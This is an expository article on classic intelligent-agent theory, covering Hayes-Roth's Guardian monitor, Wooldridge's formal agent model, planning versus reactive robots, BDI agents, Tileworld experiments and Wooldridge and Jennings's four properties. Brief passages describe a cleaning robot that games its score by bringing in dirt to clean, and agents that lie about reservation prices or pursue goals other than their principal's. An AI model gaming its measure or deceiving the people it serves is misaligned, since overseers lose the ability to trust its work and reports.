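# Intelligent agents as systems that perceive, reason and act: the four properties of Wooldridge and Jennings and their use for agents in markets

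## Agents as systems that perceive, reason and act

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses its environment and acts on it to meet some objective. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can sense or affect, including other agents. Some robots fit this description, and so does a program that monitors a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives, or one that monitors prices and places orders. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the term in earnest in the late 1980s and have argued ever since over what separates an agent from any other program. The distinction is hard to draw because nearly every program takes input and produces output.

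In their 1995 survey *Intelligent agents*, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings required an agent to have autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford University instead defined an agent by what it does continuously while it runs. Her account is the simpler place to begin because it describes the parts of an agent and how they affect each other.

### Hayes-Roth's three functions and the Guardian monitor

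*Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (Hayes-Roth, 1993) defines intelligent agents by three functions they perform continuously: perception, reasoning and action. Agents perceive changing conditions in their environment and act to affect those conditions. They reason to interpret percepts (individual items of information received from the environment), solve problems, draw inferences and decide what to do.

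The word "continuously" excludes programs such as compilers, which read a file, write another and stop. An agent keeps running while its environment changes. The need for both perception and action also excludes MYCIN, a well-known medical program that advised doctors on treating blood infections. It had no sensors, drawing its conclusions from facts that a user typed in, and it did not treat patients itself. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter, calls such programs disembodied because they rely on people to supply information about the world and to act on their advice.

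Perception usually informs reasoning, and reasoning guides action. Hayes-Roth's agent design also includes what she called reflex arcs, which connect the perception system to the action system and bypass reasoning. Operations on this path run at least ten times faster than reasoning does. Reasoning can also change what the agent perceives next.

Guardian, an experimental program that Hayes-Roth and her colleagues built to monitor patients in intensive care, shows why the path from reasoning back to perception matters. Bedside sensors may deliver around 100 variables several times a second, and laboratory results and X-rays arrive at irregular intervals. Each observation can trigger several reasoning operations, each of which can trigger more, so a program that tried to follow up everything would soon fall behind. Guardian's perception system therefore filters the data, using three settings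 that the reasoning system sends it while the program runs: an overall data rate, a relevance value for each variable, and the form the data should take, such as raw numbers or running averages. It divides the data rate among the variables in proportion to their relevance. However, the designers fix a critical range for each variable in advance, and the perception system passes on any value in that range regardless of the settings.

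Hayes-Roth traces one episode with a simulated patient. At first nothing is wrong, and Guardian carries out general monitoring of heart rate, blood pressure and other variables. When a blood pressure reading is abnormally low, Guardian can either run one of two diagnostic methods or revise its control plan, the set of priorities by which it selects its next operation. Guardian chooses to revise the plan, adding a quick response to the low blood pressure and giving general monitoring a lower priority. As a result, the perception system passes on fewer readings. Blood pressure keeps its relevance value, while the values of the other variables fall. Guardian then runs the quicker diagnostic method, which traces the problem to low fluid intake, and increases the patient's fluids. Once another check shows that blood pressure is normal, the emergency plan lapses and the data rate returns to its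 earlier level.

A second mechanism adjusts the data rate without any emergency. Incoming observations wait in a buffer of limited size. The agent lowers the rate if the buffer starts to fill, because reasoning is not keeping up, and raises it if the buffer starts to empty, because some reasoning capacity is unused.

Hayes-Roth acknowledges that filtering has drawbacks. She describes two runs in which a patient develops low blood pressure and then a dangerous rise in airway pressure. In the first, the control plan puts monitoring ahead of less urgent problems, so Guardian suspends its work on the blood pressure, deals with the airway sooner and stays sensitive to unrelated data such as heart rate. In the second, the plan tells Guardian to respond to every problem at once, so it finishes with the blood pressure earlier and the airway later, and takes in less other data in the meantime. Which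 run is better depends on how one values these outcomes.

Hayes-Roth cites an early experiment, from 1989, in which selective perception cut Guardian's input to less than 10% of the sensed data without reducing the quality of its performance. But the version she described in 1993 monitored only about twenty continuously sensed variables, and she had applied it to only a few realistic but simple scenarios. These results support the design but are little evidence of how Guardian would have performed on a ward.

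In medicine, *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI agents in cardiology, still divides their components into perception, reasoning and action. It emphasizes perception because an agent that cannot combine scans, laboratory values and free-text notes will lack the clinical awareness it needs to work on its own.

### The model in symbols

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, gave a much wider definition that also covers systems far simpler than Guardian. They defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands, motors or a screen. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate case whose list of percepts is always empty. They accepted this because they meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the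 world into agents and non-agents. Critics soon objected that this definition makes every program an agent.

A definition that wide needs very little machinery, and Wooldridge's chapter supplies it. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, P the set of percepts, I the set of the agent's internal states (whatever it has in memory), and A the set of actions open to it. Three functions then describe the agent:

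- *see*: S → P turns the current state of the environment into a percept.
- *next*: I × P → I takes the present internal state and the new percept, and gives the new internal state.
- *action*: I → A selects an action from the internal state.

If the agent is in internal state i and the environment is in state s, the agent's next action is *action*(*next*(i, *see*(s))). Hayes-Roth's perception corresponds to *see*, and her reasoning to *next* and *action* together. None of the three functions covers carrying out the action, since *action* only selects it. Wooldridge describes the environment's response with a further function, *env*: S × A → ℘(S), which takes a state and an action and gives the set of states that could result. If that set has more than one member, the same action in the same state can have different results, so an agent has to be ready for its actions to fail.

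Wooldridge's standing example is the thermostat. It bases its choice on the present alone, which makes it what he calls a purely reactive agent, and so *next* has almost nothing to do. To fit it into the model, let the internal state simply be a copy of the latest percept. Suppose that the last reading was "temperature OK" and that the room has since cooled. One full cycle runs as follows:

1. The room is in a cold state s, and *see*(s) gives the percept "too cold".
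2. *next*("temperature OK", "too cold") gives the new internal state "too cold".
3. *action*("too cold") gives "heating on", and the heater starts.
4. The environment moves to a new state. Usually the room gets warmer, but if somebody has left the door open it may stay cold. The thermostat takes its next reading in either case, and the cycle starts over.

### States that give the same percept

The functions *next* and *action* receive only the percept that *see* produces, not the state of the environment itself, so an agent cannot distinguish between states that produce the same percept. Wooldridge illustrates this by adding an irrelevant fact to the thermostat's world. The room is either warm enough or too cold, and John Major either is or is not Prime Minister of Britain, which makes four possible states. The thermostat has only two percepts. It receives "too cold" in both of the cold states,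 whoever is in office, so it cannot tell them apart.

The function *see* divides the set of states S into groups, where two states s and s′ belong to the same group if *see*(s) = *see*(s′). The larger the groups, the weaker the agent's perception. It ranges from perfect, when every state produces a different percept, to none at all, when all states produce the same one.

An agent that starts from the same internal state must select the same action in all states that give it the same percept. Better reasoning cannot change this, because the percept contains no information about how those states differ. This hardly matters for a thermostat, which cannot perceive who is Prime Minister, but it matters more for a program that buys spare parts and receives only their prices. A sound part and a defective one at ten dollars each give the program the same percept, so it will buy both or neither.

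Memory sometimes helps, since two states that look alike now may have looked different a moment ago. Guardian depends on this in another of Hayes-Roth's scenarios. The patient has no oximeter attached, so Guardian cannot sense the oxygen level in the arteries. It can sense the pressure in the airway, which is high and rising. It infers that too little oxygen is getting through, turns up the oxygen on the ventilator, and records an expectation that the arterial level will rise. Further diagnosis then points to a hole in the lung. Guardian replaces its earlier expectation with one that the level will keep falling and the patient may die, and it now plans for a chest tube to be inserted immediately. Every step concerning arterial oxygen rests on internal state, so a wrong inference would have gone uncorrected until somebody took a blood sample or attached an oximeter.

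### Why internal state adds no power

The model can also include the past without internal state, by giving the agent its entire record of percepts each time it acts. In its most general form, *action* is therefore a function from percept sequences to actions, written P* → A. Wooldridge states that an agent with internal state, however it organises its memory, can do no more than an agent defined by such a function, and leaves the proof to the reader as an exercise.

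Any agent with internal state can be replaced by a function from percept sequences to actions. The function starts from the agent's initial state, applies *next* to the percepts one after another, and then applies *action* to the resulting state. It always selects the same action as the original agent, so the two can produce exactly the same courses of events in any environment. Wooldridge calls such agents behaviourally equivalent. Conversely, any rule on percept sequences can be implemented by an agent with internal state. The state is the list of percepts so far, *next* adds the newest percept to the end, and *action* applies the rule to the list.

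A thermostat that switches the heating off only after two "OK" readings in a row, to avoid flicking on and off, is not purely reactive, because the latest percept alone no longer determines its action. A manufacturer could build it with three internal states: no "OK" since the last cold reading, one "OK", and two or more. The heating is on in the first two states and off in the third. The rule "heating off if the last two percepts were both OK, otherwise on" describes the same behaviour without internal states. Someone watching the heater could not tell which description the manufacturer had used.

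People build agents with internal state because the equivalence ignores how much memory an agent needs. A list of all percepts grows without limit, and no computer can hold it. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) starts from this fact and defines a bounded agent as one with a finite set of internal states, which it updates from the current state, the latest observation and the latest action. Such an agent keeps a summary of its history and loses the rest. Writing out the full rule as a table is also impractical. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for an agent that only plays chess would have about 35^100 entries, a number with 155 digits.

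In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping from percept histories to actions, from the agent program, the code that implements it on a particular machine. While a program is still computing, its agent function gives a null action, so a slow program and a fast one implement different functions even if they would eventually reach the same answer. Their example is a chess program that selects the right move but takes 10^50 times too long.

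The distinction between an agent's function and its program also matters for what an observer can learn. Russell and Norvig point out that one could in principle discover an agent's function by trying every possible percept sequence and recording the responses. Even this experiment, which is impossible in practice, would not identify the program, because many different programs could implement the same function.

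### One who acts, and one who acts for another

So far "agent" has meant something that acts. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, trace this sense to the dictionary, which defines an agent as one who exerts power or produces an effect. They observe that action alone is too weak a criterion, since a transistor would meet it. In ordinary English, an agent can also be someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, found that the definitions in use at the time relied on one or both of these senses. An IBM white paper, for instance, described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations on behalf of a user. Franklin and Graesser based their own definition on the first sense, because anyone who acts for another must also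 act.

In most economic theory, an agent is a decision-maker, such as a household or firm, that chooses among options according to its preferences and constraints. Russell and Norvig's rational agent is similar. It takes whatever action it expects to do best by some performance measure, given its percepts so far and its built-in knowledge. A rational action can still turn out badly. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and is killed by a door that has fallen off an airliner, acted rationally on what he could perceive. Economists have often assumed that agents are perfectly rational, which, as Russell and Subramanian note, lets them prove theorems about markets in equilibrium. The economist Herbert Simon objected that real economic entities have limited time and ability to deliberate, and the same is true of every agent program.

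In the study of contracts and employment, by contrast, an agent acts on behalf of another person or firm, called the principal. The usual worry is that the agent will pursue something other than what the principal wants. Russell and Norvig describe a similar problem that can arise even when the agent isn't selfish. They assume that an outside observer sets the performance measure, and they warn that an agent will often satisfy the measure as stated rather than as intended. For example, a clever cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it picks up will carry dirt in each morning so that it can clean it up again.

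A program that bids in auctions for a customer is an agent in both senses, because it makes decisions and does so on someone else's behalf. Wooldridge's model describes only the decision-making, and nothing in S, P, I or A represents the customer. A program can therefore run through its cycle without error and still pay more than the customer wanted to spend.

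## Reacting to events and pursuing goals: the work of 1986 to 1994

The functions *next* and *action* describe how an agent chooses what to do, but not how to design an agent that chooses well. In the mid-1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence split over how to do this. Most wanted agents to plan, which means to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal and then carry it out. A smaller group thought planning was too slow for a changing world and tied sensing to action as directly as they could. Two of the four properties in the 1995 definition, reactivity and pro-activeness, come out of this dispute. Reactivity means responding promptly to changes, and pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

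### Planning and its cost

A planner starts with a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The planner looks for an action whose postconditions match the goal, treats that action's preconditions as new goals, and works backwards until it reaches the present situation.

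When an agent has several goals at once, achieving one can block another. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, uses a well-known puzzle with three blocks. Block c sits on block a, block b is on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If it starts by putting b on c, it can't move a, which is under both other blocks. If it starts by clearing a and putting it on b, it can't move b, which is now under a. The solution is to put c on the table, then b on c, then a on b. Chapman's planner, TWEAK, finds this solution by leaving the order of the steps open until a conflict forces a choice.

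Chapman proved that every plan TWEAK returns will work and that TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists. He also proved that no upper limit can be put on how long this takes, because any computation can be rewritten as a planning problem. He noted that this second proof needs an infinitely large starting situation, and that it shows the shortest plan may be enormously long, not that the search for it is hard.

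Chapman's result about richer kinds of action is more worrying in practice. TWEAK cannot represent an action whose effects depend on the situation. Suppose that block d has room for two more blocks, and a plan puts a, b and c on it in no fixed order. TWEAK would check the other steps one at a time, find that each still leaves a space, and approve a plan in which the last block does not fit. A program with $100 to spend could make the same mistake with three $50 purchases. Chapman proved that once actions like these are allowed, even checking whether something must be true at a given point in a partly ordered plan is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

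Wooldridge and Jennings took these results to suggest that even refined planners would be unusable in any system with time limits. That is a little stronger than what Chapman claimed. He saw roughly three ways out: hope that the hard cases are rare, accept plans that sometimes fail, or give up generality and write special tests for particular kinds of problem. A worst-case theorem removes the guarantee that a general planner will answer before a deadline, but a planner may still be quick on the problems somebody actually has. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, later settled a question Chapman had left open, by working out which kinds of action make planning decidable.

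Deadlines matter because the world can change while an agent is planning. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the standard robot of the early 1980s as a one-way chain in which sensors fed a model of the world, the model fed a planner, and the planner's output went to the motors. If something changed during planning, the plan could be useless before the robot moved. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot still carried out the remaining steps, which were not planned for the new situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its emergency stop button.

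### Brooks's layered robots

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) built a series of complete control systems, one on top of another. In the standard design, by contrast, every link of the chain has to exist before the robot can do anything. Brooks listed eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects, then wandering about without hitting anything, then heading for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels include map-making, planning and reasoning about how objects behave. The lowest layer makes a working robot by itself, and its builders debug it thoroughly and never alter it again.

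Each layer is a network of simple machines that send one another messages along wires. One module for avoiding obstacles treats every point the sonar detects as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. It adds these forces to a pull toward the heading it has been given and steers in the resulting direction. A higher layer overrides a lower one by putting its own data on the lower layer's wires and suppressing what would normally flow there. The lower layer keeps running, so the robot still behaves sensibly, though less cleverly, if the higher layer has nothing ready in time.

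The 1986 robot wandered around laboratories and machine rooms, and the upper levels of Brooks's design still included maps and plans. By 1990 he had gone further, arguing that intelligent behaviour needs neither explicit representations nor the kind of abstract reasoning planners use. Chapman, who had come to similar doubts through his own theorems, worked with Philip Agre on PENGI, a program that controlled the main character in a simulated computer game. Its premise was that most everyday activity is routine, so a designer can build most decisions into something like a fixed circuit. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, called this kind of work interesting but left open whether it would be feasible in complex domains.

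The robots were at first a great success. Gat recalls them moving quickly around the laboratory while the planning robots were still planning. But the most ambitious of them, Herbert, which was meant to fetch soda cans in an office, was very unreliable. Gat found no record of its ever completing the task without a fault, and as of 1998 no other robot built on Brooks's scheme had matched its abilities. One weakness was the lack of memory. Sonar can miss a wall when the sound bounces off at an angle, and a robot that keeps no record of the wall it detected a moment ago may drive into it.

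Another small robot, Tooth, had a different layered design, in which higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them. It reliably collected coffee cups and carried them to a light over dozens of trials. But giving it a different task meant rewriting its program, so it pursued a goal only in the sense that its builders had programmed one in. According to Innes Ferguson, whose 1992 thesis Wooldridge and Jennings quote, an agent can manage without deliberation only if it can always tell from its surroundings what to do next, its task has no overall constraints that it must work out along the way, and its builders can rank its goals in advance. Many useful jobs don't meet all three conditions.

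### Hybrid and belief-desire-intention designs

An obvious remedy was to build both kinds of system into one agent. Ferguson's own design, TouringMachines, had a reactive layer of simple rules for events too quick for the other layers to handle, a planning layer, and a modelling layer that represented other agents to spot conflicts between goals. All three ran at once and could propose incompatible actions, so another set of rules had to choose among them. Wooldridge and Jennings thought this was the weak point of hybrids in general, because nobody yet had a clean, well-motivated way to manage the interactions between layers.

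Several groups independently arrived at three-layer designs at about the same time, and Gat thinks this is because of how each layer uses internal state. The controller keeps almost none, so it has little that can go out of date. The sequencer stores what has happened so far and uses it to switch the controller between behaviours. The deliberator makes predictions, which is slow, so the sequencer may switch behaviours several times before a plan is ready.

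Belief-desire-intention designs are a different approach, which owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the outcomes it would like, and intentions are the ones it has committed to. Commitment leaves the agent with less to think about, because once it has settled on going somewhere, it can ignore any option that would stop it from getting there.

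The best known of these designs is the Procedural Reasoning System. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes tests of it on a robot called Flakey, which was given navigation and emergency tasks in a space-station scenario. The system holds a library of partly worked-out plans, each with a condition for starting it. A plan can start because it serves a current goal or because something in the environment has changed, so a single mechanism covers both pursuing goals and responding to events. The active plans are the system's intentions. According to Georgeff and Lansky, earlier systems usually worked out the whole course of action before starting, to make sure it would reach the goal. Their robot could start before the details were settled, which gives up some assurance about the outcome but means the plan relies on fewer detailed assumptions that events could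 prove wrong.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, write the control loop of such an agent roughly as follows:

1. Take in the next percept and update the beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the current intentions.
3. If so, generate options, choose among them, and make a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. Carry out the next action in the plan, then return to step 1.

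Nearly all the difficulty is in step 2. Reconsidering takes time, which is wasted if the agent keeps the same intentions. But an agent that never reconsiders will keep working towards goals that have become impossible.

### Kinny and Georgeff's Tileworld experiments

The Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990, is a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes. They designed it to let researchers adjust the agent and the environment separately and see which kinds of agent suit which conditions. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to measure how much commitment helps an agent. In this version, holes appear on the grid and later vanish, and the agent scores by reaching them before they do. Effectiveness is the agent's score divided by the maximum possible score.

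They varied how fast the grid changes relative to the agent's speed (the rate of world change) and how long the agent takes to form a plan (planning time). Holes continue to come and go while the agent plans. They then compared three degrees of commitment. A cautious agent replans after every step, a normal agent after four steps, and a bold agent only after carrying out the whole plan.

Suppose a hole is eight steps away and forming a plan takes as long as two steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 10 units of time. The normal agent plans twice and needs 12, while the cautious agent plans eight times and needs 24. If planning takes no time, all three arrive after eight. If the hole vanishes after the first step, the cautious agent changes course at once, while the normal agent walks three more unnecessary steps and the bold agent walks seven.

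In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, bold agents did better when planning was slow, because cautious agents spent so much of their time planning. When planning was quick and the world changed fast, cautious agents did about as well. Kinny and Georgeff also tried a bold agent that abandoned its plan only when its target vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents throughout. It was therefore more useful to ask which events should make an agent reconsider its plan than how often it should do so.

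Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to watch its fuel, build stockpiles of tiles, and match the shapes of tiles to holes for extra points. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. On average, the most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was largest at intermediate rates and was not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. Commitment helps less in a slow world because the agent has time to think anyway and few new options to consider. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of its tasks, so passing over a good opportunity does more harm. Past a certain point, more commitment did not improve performance.

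All these agents followed a policy fixed in advance. Schut and Wooldridge later built one that chose at each step whether to keep its current hole or look for a new one, by comparing the distance to the current hole with an estimate of what it might gain from looking. When planning took no time, their bold agent scored higher than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds and lower in faster ones, and the adaptive agent beat both at every speed. When planning took a long time, the adaptive agent scored about as well as the bold one while taking far fewer steps. However, the experimenters gave it an advantage by telling it how often holes appear. There is still no general rule for when an agent should reconsider. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, finds the existing principles either too closely tied to one task or too demanding to compute.

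### Perfect perception and a single agent

Kinny and Georgeff's agent perceived the whole grid correctly and instantly. Its best strategy depended on this, because an agent can replan when its target vanishes only if it knows the target is gone. With late or mistaken reports, it might keep walking toward an empty square or give up a hole that was still there. The experiments counted the time spent planning but not the time spent perceiving, so they cannot show how often an agent should look, or at what. For Guardian, which had to discard most of its sensor data to keep up, these questions were a large part of the problem.

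The experimenters had also decided that the agent would pursue holes, and it chose only which one to go for. Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that most research of the time assumed a single, well-defined goal, and that agents would have to generate their own goals to be really autonomous and pro-active.

The main limitation of Kinny and Georgeff's experiments is that they used only one agent. The experimenters set the rate at which holes vanished, so the agent's commitment had no effect on the conditions it faced. A second agent would change this. If both set out for the same hole, the slower one would lose it, and a rival that could predict a bold agent's route could leave that hole alone and collect the others. Boldness might even help an agent if its rivals learned to keep out of its way, as stubbornness sometimes helps in a negotiation. The results are therefore evidence about how an agent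 copes with change, but not with competitors.

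## The four properties set out by Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995

By the mid-1990s, people were using the word "agent" for programs as different as email filters and air traffic control systems. The consultancy Ovum predicted that the agent industry would be worth about US$3.5 billion by 2000. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people who built agents as much as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other artificial intelligence researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings thought researchers could manage without an agreed definition as long as they were building useful things. But they feared that if nobody discussed the question, "agent" might become a "noise" term and confuse researchers.

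In their earlier survey, Wooldridge and Jennings had rejected definitions of an agent based on action. They had also rejected a requirement for "high-level" functions such as explicit logical reasoning, because it would exclude Brooks's robots along with transistors and thermostats. Instead, they counted a system as an agent if people can most conveniently describe it in terms of beliefs and desires. In 1995 they kept this idea for a stronger notion of agency and began with a weaker one, a list of four properties that they thought captured the most general use of the word "agent".

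### Autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness

Wooldridge and Jennings call an agent autonomous if it operates "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state. They cite Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), which treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and something it is autonomous from, such as the stimuli around it or the influence of other agents. The requirement excludes tools that a person operates step by step, such as a text editor, which waits for each keystroke. By contrast, the Unix program xbiff checks a mailbox for new mail whether or not anybody is at the keyboard.

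The definition of autonomy does not specify how much control an agent needs. In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) show autonomy as a scale from simple machines, which have none, to people, who have full autonomy. An agent can also hand a decision to a higher authority when that is beneficial. Jennings and Wooldridge explain in *Applications of Intelligent Agents* that the right level is difficult to set, because an agent that keeps asking for guidance distracts its user needlessly, while one that never asks may exceed its authority.

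Social ability means that agents interact with other agents, and possibly with people, through "some kind of agent-communication language". The idea comes from *Software Agents* by Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994), who wanted programs to work together even when different people had written them at different times and in different languages. In ordinary object-oriented programming, the same message can mean different things to different parts of a program. Genesereth and Ketchpel proposed a common language in which a message means the same to every receiver and can carry facts, goals, commands or whole scripts. They set no minimum for an agent's internal complexity, so an agent could be as simple as a subroutine.

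A thermostat has no social ability in this sense, because it only signals "on" or "off" to the heater. The 1995 survey opens with an imagined example of systems that do have it. When freak weather knocks out air traffic control in a country called Ruritania, the computer systems of neighbouring countries negotiate with each other to deal with the affected flights.

An agent is reactive if it perceives its environment and responds "in a timely fashion to changes that occur in it". The environment can be the physical world, the Internet, a group of other agents, or a user at a screen. A thermostat is reactive, but the planning robots of the early 1980s were not, because they carried out the rest of a plan after the world had changed. How quickly an agent must respond depends on its environment. A minute's delay makes little difference to a heating system but could cause a bidder to lose an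 auction.

Pro-activeness means that agents "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative", rather than only responding to events. In another of the survey's imagined cases, an email arrives saying that a conference has accepted the user's paper. The user's personal digital assistant, a program that sorts mail and news, alerts the user to the message. Then, without prompting, it searches databases for travel options and presents the cheapest and most convenient ones. The program xbiff would only change its icon when the same email arrived.

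One episode like this cannot establish that a program is pro-active, because a fixed rule that started a travel search whenever an acceptance arrived would have produced the same behaviour. The difference would show if something went wrong. If every flight were full, for instance, an assistant with the goal of getting its user to the conference would look at trains, while a program following the fixed rule would take no further action.

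Wooldridge pointed out in his 1999 chapter that reactivity and goal-directed behaviour are each easy to build alone. A table linking events to responses is reactive, and any ordinary procedure is goal-directed, since its programmer wrote it to produce a certain result from certain starting conditions. Balancing the two is hard, and Wooldridge observed that human managers often get it wrong too. He considered the problem still open eight years after Kinny and Georgeff's Tileworld experiments.

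### Weak and strong notions of agency

The four properties make up what Wooldridge and Jennings call the weak notion of agency. It describes how a program behaves without specifying how it works internally. They suggest picturing an agent as a Unix-style process, a program that runs alongside others on the same computer, with the four properties added. One of their examples is the softbot, or software robot. It issues commands both to act on its environment, such as by moving or compressing files, and to sense it, such as by listing the files in a directory.

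Under the strong notion, people also describe or build the system using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The Procedural Reasoning System qualifies because it stores beliefs and intentions as data. Other systems qualify only because people find it useful to describe them this way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing things the intentional stance. One predicts what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. People do this with each other all the time. We can understand that Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain without knowing anything about her brain.

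The problem with the intentional stance is that it works on almost anything. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) shows that one can treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking the switch as our way of communicating our desires. This account is consistent and fits everything the switch does. But Shoham says it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

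However, fully understanding a mechanism doesn't always provide a simpler description of it. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of a menu that appears when somebody clicks on an icon. Even with a complete technical description of the computer, explaining the menu that way would hardly be practical. It is easier to say that the program took the click as a request. They conclude that an agent, in this stronger sense, is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

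Whether something is an agent then depends partly on who is describing it. A shopper, who can only guess at a pricing program's goals, might see it as an agent, while the programmer who wrote it might see a short list of rules. Shoham accepts this consequence and places agenthood "in the mind of the programmer", because a component becomes an agent when somebody chooses to analyse and control it in mental terms.

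Programmers still have to justify using mental terms. If the labels were arbitrary, Shoham notes, one could swap "belief" and "commitment", or replace them with "F112" and "F358", and lose nothing. He sets three conditions for using a mental term: a precise theory of it that roughly matches its everyday meaning, a demonstration that the machine obeys the theory, and evidence that the theory helps people analyse or design the machine. He gives a successful example from computer networks, where researchers had found themselves reasoning that processor B would hold back a message because it knew that processor A did not yet know the network was working again. A formal logic of knowledge let them turn such reasoning into proofs.

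Ordinary logic is unsuitable for this purpose. Suppose Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, so the usual rules let us swap the names and conclude that she believes Cronos is the father of Jupiter. That conclusion may be false if she doesn't know they are the same god. Wooldridge and Jennings use a card game to explain the standard remedy, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. A player lists every possible deal of the cards and crosses out those that conflict with what she knows. Each remaining deal is a possible world, and she believes whatever is true in all of them.

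If W is the set of worlds that an agent's information leaves open, the agent believes φ when φ is true in every member of W. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, because if ψ follows from φ, then ψ is also true in every member of W. No real program could work out all these consequences. Shoham considers the idealisation harmless for the networked processors, whose knowledge was very simple. It would be useless for studying cryptographic protocols based on number theory, because their security depends on how hard it is to work out what follows from public information.

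### Honesty and helpfulness are optional

Wooldridge and Jennings also list four attributes that researchers sometimes discuss in connection with agents. They require none of them:

- Mobility is the ability to move around an electronic network.
- Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information.
- Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each will always try to do what others ask of it.
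- Rationality is, roughly, the assumption that an agent will act to achieve its goals and not to frustrate them, as far as its beliefs allow.

An agent therefore need not be honest or helpful. A selling program that lies about its reservation price, the lowest price it will accept, can have all four required properties. Rationality is optional too, so the program's owner can't assume it will bargain well just because it meets the definition.

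For benevolence, Wooldridge and Jennings cite *Deals Among Rational Agents* by Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), who observed that almost everyone working on groups of agents assumed that the agents' goals were identical or at least did not conflict. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it, objecting that real agents often have goals of their own. In their model, each agent names the joint outcomes it would accept. Any outcome that every agent has named can become a binding deal, and if there are several, a fair arbiter picks one. They added that a common goal doesn't remove every conflict. For example, robots building a space station together may still need to negotiate when one of them runs low on fuel.

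Galliers (1989), in *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict*, also declined to assume that agents are benevolent or sincere. She defined truthfulness, lying, revealing and concealing as properties of individual acts of communication, so an agent could be truthful in one message and deceptive in the next. She tested her theory on a record of a real trade union negotiation and on the scene in *Othello* where Iago provokes Othello's jealousy. Shoham, by contrast, made honesty one of the constraints that his programming framework places on agents.

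### The revised definition of 1998 and 1999

A few years later, Jennings and Wooldridge rearranged their list. They defined an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. An intelligent agent must also be flexible, by which they meant responsive, proactive and social. Wooldridge drew the same distinction in 1999. Autonomy was therefore the only one of the four properties from 1995 still required of every agent, and the other three were required only of intelligent agents.

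They did not apply this distinction consistently. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, made flexibility part of the definition of an agent, with no separate category for intelligent ones. Jennings and Wooldridge drew the distinction, but then said that "agent" would mean "intelligent agent" in the rest of their chapter. All three texts attribute their definitions to the 1995 survey, whose list does not make this division. Later writers have repeated this attribution, as in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), which credits the wording about "flexible and autonomous action" to Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995. The properties themselves remain in use. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) lists all four as common defining characteristics of agents, along with strong reasoning.

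The phrase "design objectives" refers to the purposes of whoever built the agent. In slides for the second edition of his textbook, Wooldridge instead wrote of "delegated goals", which draws on the other sense of "agent", someone who acts on another's behalf. Design objectives and delegated goals can differ. For example, the firm that designs a shopping program may want it to favour certain sellers, while the customer who delegates a purchase to it wants the lowest price.

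Social ability changed more than the other properties. In 1995 it meant interacting through an agent language. By 1999, Wooldridge considered exchanging information trivial, since millions of computers did it every day. The hard part was getting others with their own goals to cooperate. An agent might have to reason about those goals, negotiate, and do things it would not otherwise choose to do, such as paying. Jennings and Wooldridge had explained that this would matter on the Internet because organisations with different agendas run its various parts.

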